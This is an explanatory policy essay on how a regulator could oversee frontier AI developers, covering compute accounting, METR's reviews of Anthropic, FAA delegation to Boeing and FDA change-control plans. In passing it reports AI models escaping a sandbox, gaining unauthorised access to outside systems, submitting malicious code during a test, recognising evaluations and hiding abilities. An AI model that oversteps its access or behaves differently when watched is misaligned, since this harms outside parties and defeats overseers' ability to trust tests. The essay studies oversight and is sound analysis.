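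OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the regulator could ask their cloud providers for usage records and compare them with the developer's account. This would work less well for Google or Meta, which own huge numbers of chips and would be supplying records about themselves. Each cloud provider's records also cover only its own hardware, so someone would have to combine them to spot a run spread across several providers.

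Inspectors could also use compute accounting, which compares the total computation a company reports with what its chips could have performed. Suppose Marlow's chips can perform 10^27 operations in a year. Marlow reports using 3 × 10^26 for its large run, and inspectors confirm another 5 × 10^26 for experiments and customers. That leaves 2 × 10^26 unaccounted for, enough for a secret run above 10^26.

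The gap might have an innocent explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the chips might perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a run reported as 10^25. If Marlow's run repeated calculations in the same proportion, it used 4.5 × 10^26 operations, and the unexplained remainder falls to 5 × 10^25. The chips might also have been idle for part of the year. Inspectors would need detailed logs to tell these explanations apart, and Marlow's many small experiments would be the hardest part to account for.

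In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues distinguish checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that no undeclared work exists. Compute accounting at a known data centre helps with the second task but can't find a data centre the regulator doesn't know about. Many of the technical tools they describe don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology but depend on staff being willing to talk.

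Software can also help identify what chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work using basic readings from the chips, although accuracy fell for some disguised workloads. An inspector who knows that Marlow is training something would still have to check whether it is the approved model, what data Marlow is using and whether the sandbox is secure. The records for Marlow's fifth update would show 4 × 10^25 operations, but not that the model had become far better at finding software flaws.

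Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified limit on operations might not achieve the law's purpose. Enforcing a compute threshold also takes work that neither formula includes. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulators might audit training practices just to find out who is covered, without making anyone safer. A spending threshold needs checking too, but financial auditors already examine company accounts.

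Remote records would therefore replace only a small part of an inspector's work, mainly checking a run's size and timing. They may be more useful for deciding what to inspect. If Marlow's chip use jumped for three weeks and its reports gave no reason, an inspector would know which logs to ask for.

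## Who knows enough to judge an application

An inspector who obtains Marlow's logs still has to work out what they mean. Marlow may know something it has not disclosed, such as that the model escaped its sandbox in week six. The regulator may have every log but no staff who can interpret them. Or nobody may be able to answer the question yet, such as whether a model that behaved well in every test will also behave well when it is running Marlow's own research. A law can force a company to disclose facts, and a large enough budget can attract some skilled people, but neither will settle a question that the developer's own researchers cannot.

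### Facts that stay inside the company

Drug regulators see the results of a trial at about the same time as the company that runs it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists this among the conditions that make drug approval workable. Clinics and hospitals take part in trials, so a company would struggle to conceal one. Bank regulators receive hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. AI developers had no comparable reporting duties when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, and they might never have written down some of what a reviewer would want, such as the details of internal tests.

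Developers now publish much more, but still less than they know. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a public and a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a regulator with only that statement would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

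Developers sometimes don't know what their own models have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search missed some records, which contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found those records in August because they were assembling material for METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A duty to report known incidents would not have revealed the January case before August, because nobody at Anthropic knew about it.

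### Skills the government lacks

American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. A frontier AI regulator might need only a few dozen inspectors, but they would be much harder to recruit. A new bank examiner can learn from thousands of experienced colleagues, but most people who know how a frontier training run goes wrong learned it at one of the developers, which pay far more than a government can.

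One of METR's reviews illustrates what such people add. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Any careful official could have caught that. But METR also knew from its earlier research that people answer this kind of survey unreliably, and it had run its own tests of the model. It concluded that Anthropic was right about the risk but that the report's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. A reviewer without that background might have accepted the survey, or rejected a correct conclusion because the argument for it was poor.

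### Why drug trials predict harm

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, the regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. This works when the tests predict harm, as drug tests usually do. Since 2009, for example, the FDA has told companies to look for patients whose blood tests show both injured liver cells and a build-up of bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver removes. Roughly one in ten such patients goes on to die or need a transplant, so two or three cases can indicate a risk of death even when the trial is too small to show any deaths.

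Trials also allow simple statistics. If a side effect strikes each patient independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a useful rule:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

Marlow could give its model 3,000 test tasks, see no sabotage and make the same calculation, but the result would be much less reassuring. If the model did a million tasks a day, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still allow almost 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. Marlow could address this by running far more tests, but it would be harder to make sure that the tests resemble real use. A liver reacts to a drug in the same way inside and outside a trial, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.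 Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

AI also has no equivalent of the bilirubin test, which measures a minor sign with a known link to disaster. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of such established indicators one of the two greatest obstacles to drug-style approval, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules. They distinguish between harms that experts can list but cannot assign probabilities to and harms that nobody has thought of. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour mostly look for the kinds they can imagine. Financial regulators made the same mistake before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

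Research since 2024 has not clearly narrowed the gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff now think models' ability to do AI research is getting harder to measure as it improves.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter duties on AI developers, such as registration and incident reporting, could teach regulators what to test for. But the FDA learned partly from disasters, including a medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI disasters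 might leave regulators no chance to apply what they learned.

### A verdict on the model or on the methods

A reviewer who has to approve a project must eventually say yes or no. If the science is inconclusive, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A reviewer who must be satisfied that a model is safe could refuse almost any powerful model, while one who must show that it is dangerous could refuse very few. Carpenter and Ezell warn against the most naive version of caution, in which imagining the end of the world is enough to justify the strictest response. Reviewers can make the decision less absolute by approving a model for a few months or a few hundred users, but this only helps if they know what to watch for in the meantime.

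Licensing the company lets the regulator ask questions that seem easier to answer: whether Marlow tests for the dangers it knows about, whether anyone outside the team that built the model reads the results, and what managers did the last time a result was bad. Inspectors can answer all of these from records and interviews.

However, judging a method also requires evidence that it works. Bank supervisors know from long experience that lenders who ignore their own risk limits tend to lose money. AI regulators have no comparable record of which safety procedures prevent catastrophes. Marlow could follow its procedures perfectly and still miss a model that hides its abilities, so a licence can give the false impression that somebody has dealt with the hardest question.

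Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies depend on a stream of future approvals, which gives even a profitable company a strong reason to stay on good terms with the reviewer. Under project approval, Marlow would be in the same position each time it finished a model. This is an advantage over licensing, under which Marlow would need the regulator's approval only every few years, when its licence came up for renewal.

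### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review is the best recent test of what skilled outsiders can find out. Anthropic had argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. It reasoned that the models probably could not do much serious harm covertly, that its assessments would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment.

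In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing gaps in monitoring would help anyone trying to get around it. But leaving them out gave outsiders too favourable a picture of the monitoring, which was the safeguard they most needed to judge.

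The two kinds of regulator could have reached opposite decisions on these findings. An official approving the July models one by one could have let them through, because they were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An official deciding whether Anthropic's methods justified a licence for its future models would have had good reason to hesitate. The approval would also soon have gone out of date, because it would have relied on limits that developers build each new model to overcome.

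The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced closer access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can redact certain information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

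With this access, METR next assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Even with far more facts and plenty of skill, METR could not settle the question, and readers could not check its reasoning.

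A government regulator could require the same access by law and would not need a company's permission to base a decision on what it found. It would face the same uncertainty about what the evidence meant.

### What the aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dealt with its shortage of experts by relying on the manufacturer's. Since 2009 a unit inside Boeing has done much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. By 2018 the unit had about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it. The FAA handed over more of the work as Boeing developed the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016.

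The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The official inquiries found each kind of gap that would trouble an AI regulator, though in different proportions:

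- **Missing facts.** During flight testing in 2016, Boeing let MCAS move part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials deciding on pilot training did not. A House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.
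- **Missing skills.** An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also worried about the limited experience of some staff in the FAA's Boeing office.
- **Poor judgement.** The House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

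The science was much less of a problem, because engineers already understood that sensors can fail and that a system that powerful should not depend on a single sensor. If the right people had seen a full description of the final version of MCAS, they could probably have identified the danger. An AI regulator could make all the FAA's mistakes and also lack an agreed way to measure the hazard.

The FAA responded partly by returning to case-by-case approval. In November 2019 it took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. They would not have prevented the MCAS crashes, because the fault was in the design. Congress came closer to addressing that problem in 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical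 systems and gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf.

Checking every aircraft did not catch every manufacturing fault either. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX a few months after delivery. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Factory workers had opened and closed the panel without recording the work, and the cabin wall then covered the place where the bolts should have been. The FAA was issuing all the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft at the time.

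In September 2025 the FAA restored part of the delegation, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. The trade was sensible if the inspectors did move to the factory floor, where they were more likely to notice unrecorded work. A regulator that tests only Marlow's finished models would be in the FAA's earlier position, checking the final product when the evidence of what went wrong is no longer visible.

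### Where the experts could come from

Most proposals are designed to find reviewers who understand frontier AI but don't work for the company under review. The proposals differ most in who pays the reviewers and who chooses them.

| Source of expertise | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | The government | Developers can outbid the government for staff |
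| Federally funded research centres | The government | The government | They add another step before each decision |
| Independent verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Lenient verifiers may win more business |
| Auditors promised to the White House | The developer | The developer | The promise is voluntary |
| A body funded by the whole industry | All the developers | The body | A few companies supply nearly all its money |

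Government evaluators can see classified information and cannot lose a contract by giving a developer bad news, but they can make the same mistakes developers do. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the strongest government testing teams, reported that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July 2026. The institute had left internet access on for the test. It found that no harm resulted.

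The evaluators' independence from the officials who write the standards also matters. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do technical work for the Defense Department. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would probably be better at the order's hacking tests than at judging whether a model deceives its developer, because they already know cybersecurity.

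Independent verifiers, which the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would use, could draw on a wider pool of people. But developers might choose the least demanding verifier, which would give verifiers an incentive to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. The official inquiry into the financial crisis called the agencies "key enablers" of the meltdown. A regulator could remove much of the incentive by assigning verifiers itself and setting their fees.

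Under the White House's deadline, the companies choose their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company will write its own standards, and the auditors could be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

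An industry-funded body would pool the cost and keep any one developer from hiring its own assessor. American nuclear operators set up such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants with its own staff and engineers on loan from other operators, and its ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed its success partly to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could ruin them all.

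AI developers have some of the same shared interest, but they compete much more directly. Google would probably not want an engineer on loan from OpenAI to read its training logs, so the body would need permanent staff. With only about six members, it would also depend heavily on each one. If a company that supplied a fifth of the budget threatened to leave, the body's inspectors would know how much funding they could lose. Compulsory fees avoid that threat because a company cannot stop paying when it dislikes a decision. Drug companies have paid such fees to the FDA since 1992, and nuclear licensees in Britain pay for ONR's time.

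### Dependence or ignorance

The argument over METR shows how hard it is to find someone both independent and knowledgeable. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit. Anthropic's test is narrower and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

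Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority. METR can publish a damning review, but it cannot stop a release. A law could fix this by guaranteeing evaluators access and sending their findings to an official who can refuse approval. Social ties are harder to remove, because most people who understand frontier models trained, worked or live alongside one another. A regulator that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer might have almost nobody left to hire.

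METR's reviews are some evidence that such ties need not make an evaluator timid. In May and again in October, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, while it was seeking or receiving access from the company. These are only a few reviews by one organisation, and outsiders can't tell what a less friendly reviewer would have found. Still, an inexperienced reviewer with no ties could have missed the weak survey or the significance of the monitoring gaps.

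Boeing's case suggests that a regulator's dependence on a company does the most harm when the company also controls what the regulator hears. The FAA could have used Boeing's engineers and still insisted on seeing every change to a system that could push the nose down. It could also have kept enough experts of its own to ask why that system relied on only one sensor. An AI regulator should likewise be able to borrow people from developers for testing, but its own staff should repeat some of the tests without the developer's help and decide which changes are important enough to review.

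Having a few evaluators work across several companies may be the best use of scarce experts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Someone who has seen four companies' monitoring can recognise when one company's is unusually weak, which staff inside a single developer can't easily do. But if one group assesses the whole industry, its blind spots would affect every company's assessment. Having a second group judge some cases separately would reduce that risk, but would leave those experts less time for other reviews.

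## Keeping pace with frequent changes to models

A regulator with enough skilled reviewers could still fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model about every eight weeks in 2026, so a three-month review of one model would still be running when the next was ready.

### Release intervals and review periods

The table covers each company's most capable generally available models and leaves out smaller models and restricted previews. The count starts on 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

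| Developer | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 12 |
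| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |

These two companies each released six models between February and November. A 30-day review would fit inside eight of the ten gaps between releases, but a 90-day review would fit inside none. A company that had to finish one 90-day review before starting the next could release about four models a year.

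Releases are more frequent across the industry as a whole. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts major releases from seven American and Chinese developers. They came an average of 38 days apart in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 there were 23, or about one every eight days. At that rate, a regulator that spent 30 days on each release would have about four under review at any time, and one that spent 90 days would have about eleven.

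Smaller releases come between major ones. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) date GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and efficient model, to 26 October, 22 days before GPT-6.2. A law requiring a fresh review of every model would cover both.

### How the White House got from 90 days to 30

The White House mainly changed the length of the review while drafting Executive Order 14409. The May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it. The draft made this review voluntary and contained the same disclaimer about licensing as the final order, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the review as mandatory.

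President Trump was due to sign the draft order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that Sacks had told him companies were already cooperating and that reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Industry officials had asked for 14 days instead of 90. But OpenAI supported the general shape of the order, and Gizmodo mentions a letter in which Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign.

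The order came back within two weeks. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Trump approved a 30-day version on 1 June, when he felt that enough of the industry would accept it. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, found that little else of substance had changed between the two texts.

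In these accounts, the 30-day figure comes from bargaining over what companies would tolerate, and nobody seems to have estimated how long the tests take. The public may also wait longer than 30 days, since the trusted partners usually get the model first, as the law firm Fenwick points out in its commentary *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

### When a wait is worth its cost

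A simple test shows what people would have to disagree about to prefer different review periods. A wait is worth its cost when:

q × H > d × c

Here q is the chance that the review prevents a harm, H is the size of that harm, d is the number of days lost and c is the cost of each day. The left side is the harm the review prevents on average, and the right side is the total cost of the delay.

Suppose each day's delay costs $10 million, and the harm is a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion. A 30-day wait costs $300 million, so the review is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.3%, meaning it prevents such an attack more than once in about 333 releases. The table gives the break-even q for other waits and costs.

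| Days lost | At $10 million a day | At $100 million a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 90 | 0.9% | 9% |

The chance that a review prevents a harm, q, is smaller than the chance that the model is dangerous, because the reviewers also have to find the danger and the developer has to be able to fix it. If 1% of releases would lead to such an attack and a review would stop one in five of those attacks, q is 0.2%. If each day of delay costs $10 million, that justifies a 14-day wait but not a 30-day one.

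The choice between 30 and 90 days depends on how much the extra 60 days add, since the first month of testing probably finds more than the third. Those 60 days cost $600 million, so they are worthwhile only if they raise q by at least 0.6 percentage points. If 30 days of testing gave a q of 0.5% and 90 days raised it to 0.7%, only the shorter review would be worth its cost.

All of these inputs are guesses. The cost of a day's delay should include losses to customers and to cyber defenders who could have used the model, as well as the developer's lost sales. A developer making the calculation would probably leave out much of the harm to strangers, which is a good reason for somebody else to make it. The test is also little use when a harm is so large that nobody can put a figure on it, because the test would justify almost any delay.

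It is mainly useful for separating updates that need a long review from those that don't. Suppose that each day of delay costs $10 million, and that reviewing one of Marlow's small corrections has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion harm. That review is worth $100,000, which justifies about 15 minutes of delay. If reviewing the powerful fifth update has a 0.5% chance of preventing a $100 billion harm, it is worth $500 million, which justifies 50 days. If an update repairs a broken safeguard, Marlow should usually release it before any review, because customers have the weaker version until then.

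### Reviewing while the developer works

The number of days lost, d, includes only the days by which a review postpones the release. Marlow's staff use the large model for six weeks before the public gets it. If government reviewers begin on the first day of that period, a 30-day review ends 12 days before the release and doesn't delay it. A 90-day review would delay the release by 48 days.

The May draft and the signed order both let developers consult the government about a model still under development, so checks can start early. The government had about a month of previews of GPT-5.6 before the limited launch, and the public then waited another 13 days. At $10 million a day, that wait cost $130 million, so the extra checks were worthwhile if they had more than a 0.13% chance of preventing a $100 billion harm. The 19 days without Fable 5 probably cost more per day than a late launch would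 have, because customers had already built the model into their work.

Reviewers who start early have to test an unfinished model. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI believes some early reviewers missed last-minute improvements. The worst result in that case was some unflattering reviews, but a government tester could just as easily approve a version that customers never receive.

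Marlow could give the regulator an early version for the slow tests, then freeze the final weights while the regulator repeated the most important tests. If the repeat took five days, q would need to exceed only 0.05%. Marlow could not do even one more round of training during the freeze, since that would produce another untested version.

### Rivals abroad

Foreign competition can make each day of delay more harmful to a developer. When Fable 5 went offline in June, some companies switched to cheaper Chinese models, and customers who leave for a month may not come back. According to The Next Web, the industry argues that Chinese firms faced no equivalent requirements. China does have a filing system for public chatbots, but it mainly checks content.

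Competition can also reduce what a review achieves. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If a rival will soon publish a model with the same hacking ability, holding back an American one protects the public for only a few months. That delay can prevent attacks if defenders repair their systems in time. Otherwise the review mostly postpones them, and q should be lower.

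Some effects of competition favour delaying a release. A foreign developer can train on the outputs of a public American model, so delaying the American release may slow the rival too. Some harms are also worth preventing regardless of what rivals do. If Marlow's model might break into other companies' systems without being instructed to, preventing that harm is just as worthwhile even if a Chinese model has the same skills.

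If a shared rule imposed comparable waits on developers in the United States and China, neither side would lose many customers by complying. WIRED reports that, with the June order signed, Treasury Secretary Bessent could begin exploring talks with China about a similar framework.

### The FDA's attempt to assess companies

Makers of medical software also want to change their products often, but the FDA's framework for medical devices dates from 1976, and Congress wrote it for products that change more slowly. In July 2017 the agency began a pilot to test whether it could assess a company thoroughly and then review its software products faster. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as approving products according to how much the regulator trusts the manufacturer.

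Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that the number was kept below ten because a federal agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.

The FDA conducted "excellence appraisals", some in person and some remotely. Its staff met each company's engineers, security specialists, customer-service workers and others, and looked at measures such as complaints, defects and how often the company had to reverse an update. They collected 250 measures from the pilot and other sources.

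The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of an ordinary application. Its staff first rechecked applications they had already reviewed, to see whether an appraisal summary could replace some of the software documents. Later, volunteers submitted new products through De Novo, a route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA decided each application by the ordinary review and compared that review with a mock one that used the appraisal.

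In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from data on how a company's processes worked over time than from its written procedures. Reviewers could use a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report, but summaries in between raised more questions than they answered. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions.

The most important finding for AI is that, for moderate-risk devices as a whole, an appraisal of the company could not replace separate reviews of the product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. The FDA had hoped to identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough, but concluded that this needed more work.

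The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 because it could not run the programme under existing law. It could not make participants supply extra information, and a De Novo decision would have set rules for every equivalent device, including those from companies outside the pilot. The pilot also had few devices to study, because it had nine participants and a single legal route. One expert told RAPS he had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority.

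The pilot is therefore weak evidence against licensing companies, because the FDA never tried the full approach on many products. The small number of participants would matter less for an AI regulator, since nine companies would cover most or all American frontier AI developers. The regulator would still need Congress to give it the power to demand information.

The FDA did find that it could apply what it learned about a company's development process to several of the company's products. An AI regulator could likewise examine how Marlow controls model versions, runs tests and handles incidents, then stop asking for the same documents with every model. Reviewers could spend their time instead on what each new model can do and how well its safeguards work.

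### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA has had more success with a narrower idea, letting a company ask it to approve certain future changes along with the original product. Congress gave the agency explicit power to grant such approvals in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, says they may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time.

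The FDA calls the document a predetermined change control plan. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts: the changes the company intends to make, the method for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. This gives the company more freedom than the rules for drug trials, under which the sponsor must still file each significant amendment.

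For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans could let its maker retrain it on images from two new types of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the accuracy that the new version must reach, and would include an assessment of whether improving results on the new scanners might worsen them on the old ones. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals. A version that looked for tumours would fall outside the plan, because the FDA had never considered that use.

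### An approved range for Marlow

A similar plan for Marlow would set limits on several kinds of change. The figures here are illustrative, and Marlow and the regulator would have to agree on the real ones.

| Change | Marlow may go ahead with | Approval reopens for |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to behaviour | Up to 10^24 operations in total | More training than that |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to 10^25 operations in total, on kinds of task the regulator has reviewed | More training, or a new kind of task |
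| Safeguards | Changes that block at least as many attacks in an agreed test | Removing a safeguard, or a worse result |
| Tools | Tools on an agreed list | Tools that reach new outside systems, spend money or start other agents |
| Reasoning time | Up to twice the longest time tested | Anything longer |
| Access | More customers of the same kind | Publishing the weights, or selling a version with fewer safeguards |

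Marlow's four small corrections use 4 × 10^23 operations in total, so all four could be released immediately. The fifth update uses 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, four times the limit, so it would need approval again even if nobody at Marlow had noticed how much better the model had become at finding software flaws. Customers could keep using the approved version while the update was under review.

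Limits on training are not enough, because a small amount of training can sometimes add a dangerous skill. Marlow should also run an agreed set of tests before every update and go back to the regulator if a score rises too far above that of the version the regulator approved. If Marlow compared each version only with the previous one, and the plan allowed a rise of two percentage points each time, twenty updates could raise a score by 40 points without the regulator reviewing the model again.

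The allowed rise also has to be larger than the noise in the test. Suppose the test has 200 hacking tasks and the model solves 20% of them. Even if an update changed nothing, the two versions' scores would differ by more than about four points roughly a third of the time, assuming the results were independent. With a two-point limit, harmless updates would often go back to the regulator. Marlow could use more tasks or repeat each one several times to make a tighter limit practical.

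No plan can list abilities nobody has thought of, so Marlow's would also need broader conditions. The regulator should reopen approval if the model gets into a system it was supposed to stay out of, if testers or customers discover a dangerous ability that the regulator did not consider, or if the model becomes so good at recognising tests that its scores are no longer very reliable. Some of these discoveries could come months after Marlow last changed anything.

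The regulator would still depend on Marlow to run the tests honestly and report bad results. The regulator could repeat the tests on a few updates that it chose, and withdraw the plan if the results didn't match. Marlow would then have to seek approval for every update, so it would have a strong reason to keep accurate records.

### If the regulator misses its deadline

A review deadline protects a developer only if something happens when the regulator misses it. The law could treat the regulator's silence as approval, as the American rules for new drug trials do after 30 days. EU law on services generally does the same, but lets governments make exceptions for overriding reasons of public interest.

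Automatic approval stops officials from blocking a model by never deciding. That protection would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to wait for several departments to agree and none of them had a deadline. Automatic approval also gives the government a reason to hire enough reviewers.

The risk is that a dangerous model gets through because nobody has finished examining it. If review times vary at random in the simplest way, the share of reviews still unfinished at the deadline is:

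e^(−T/m)

If models are approved automatically when the review deadline passes, then with a 30-day deadline and an average review time of 20 days, 22% of models would be approved before reviewers had finished. If a burst of applications raised the average to 30 days, that share would rise to 37%. With a 90-day deadline and a 20-day average, it would be about 1%.

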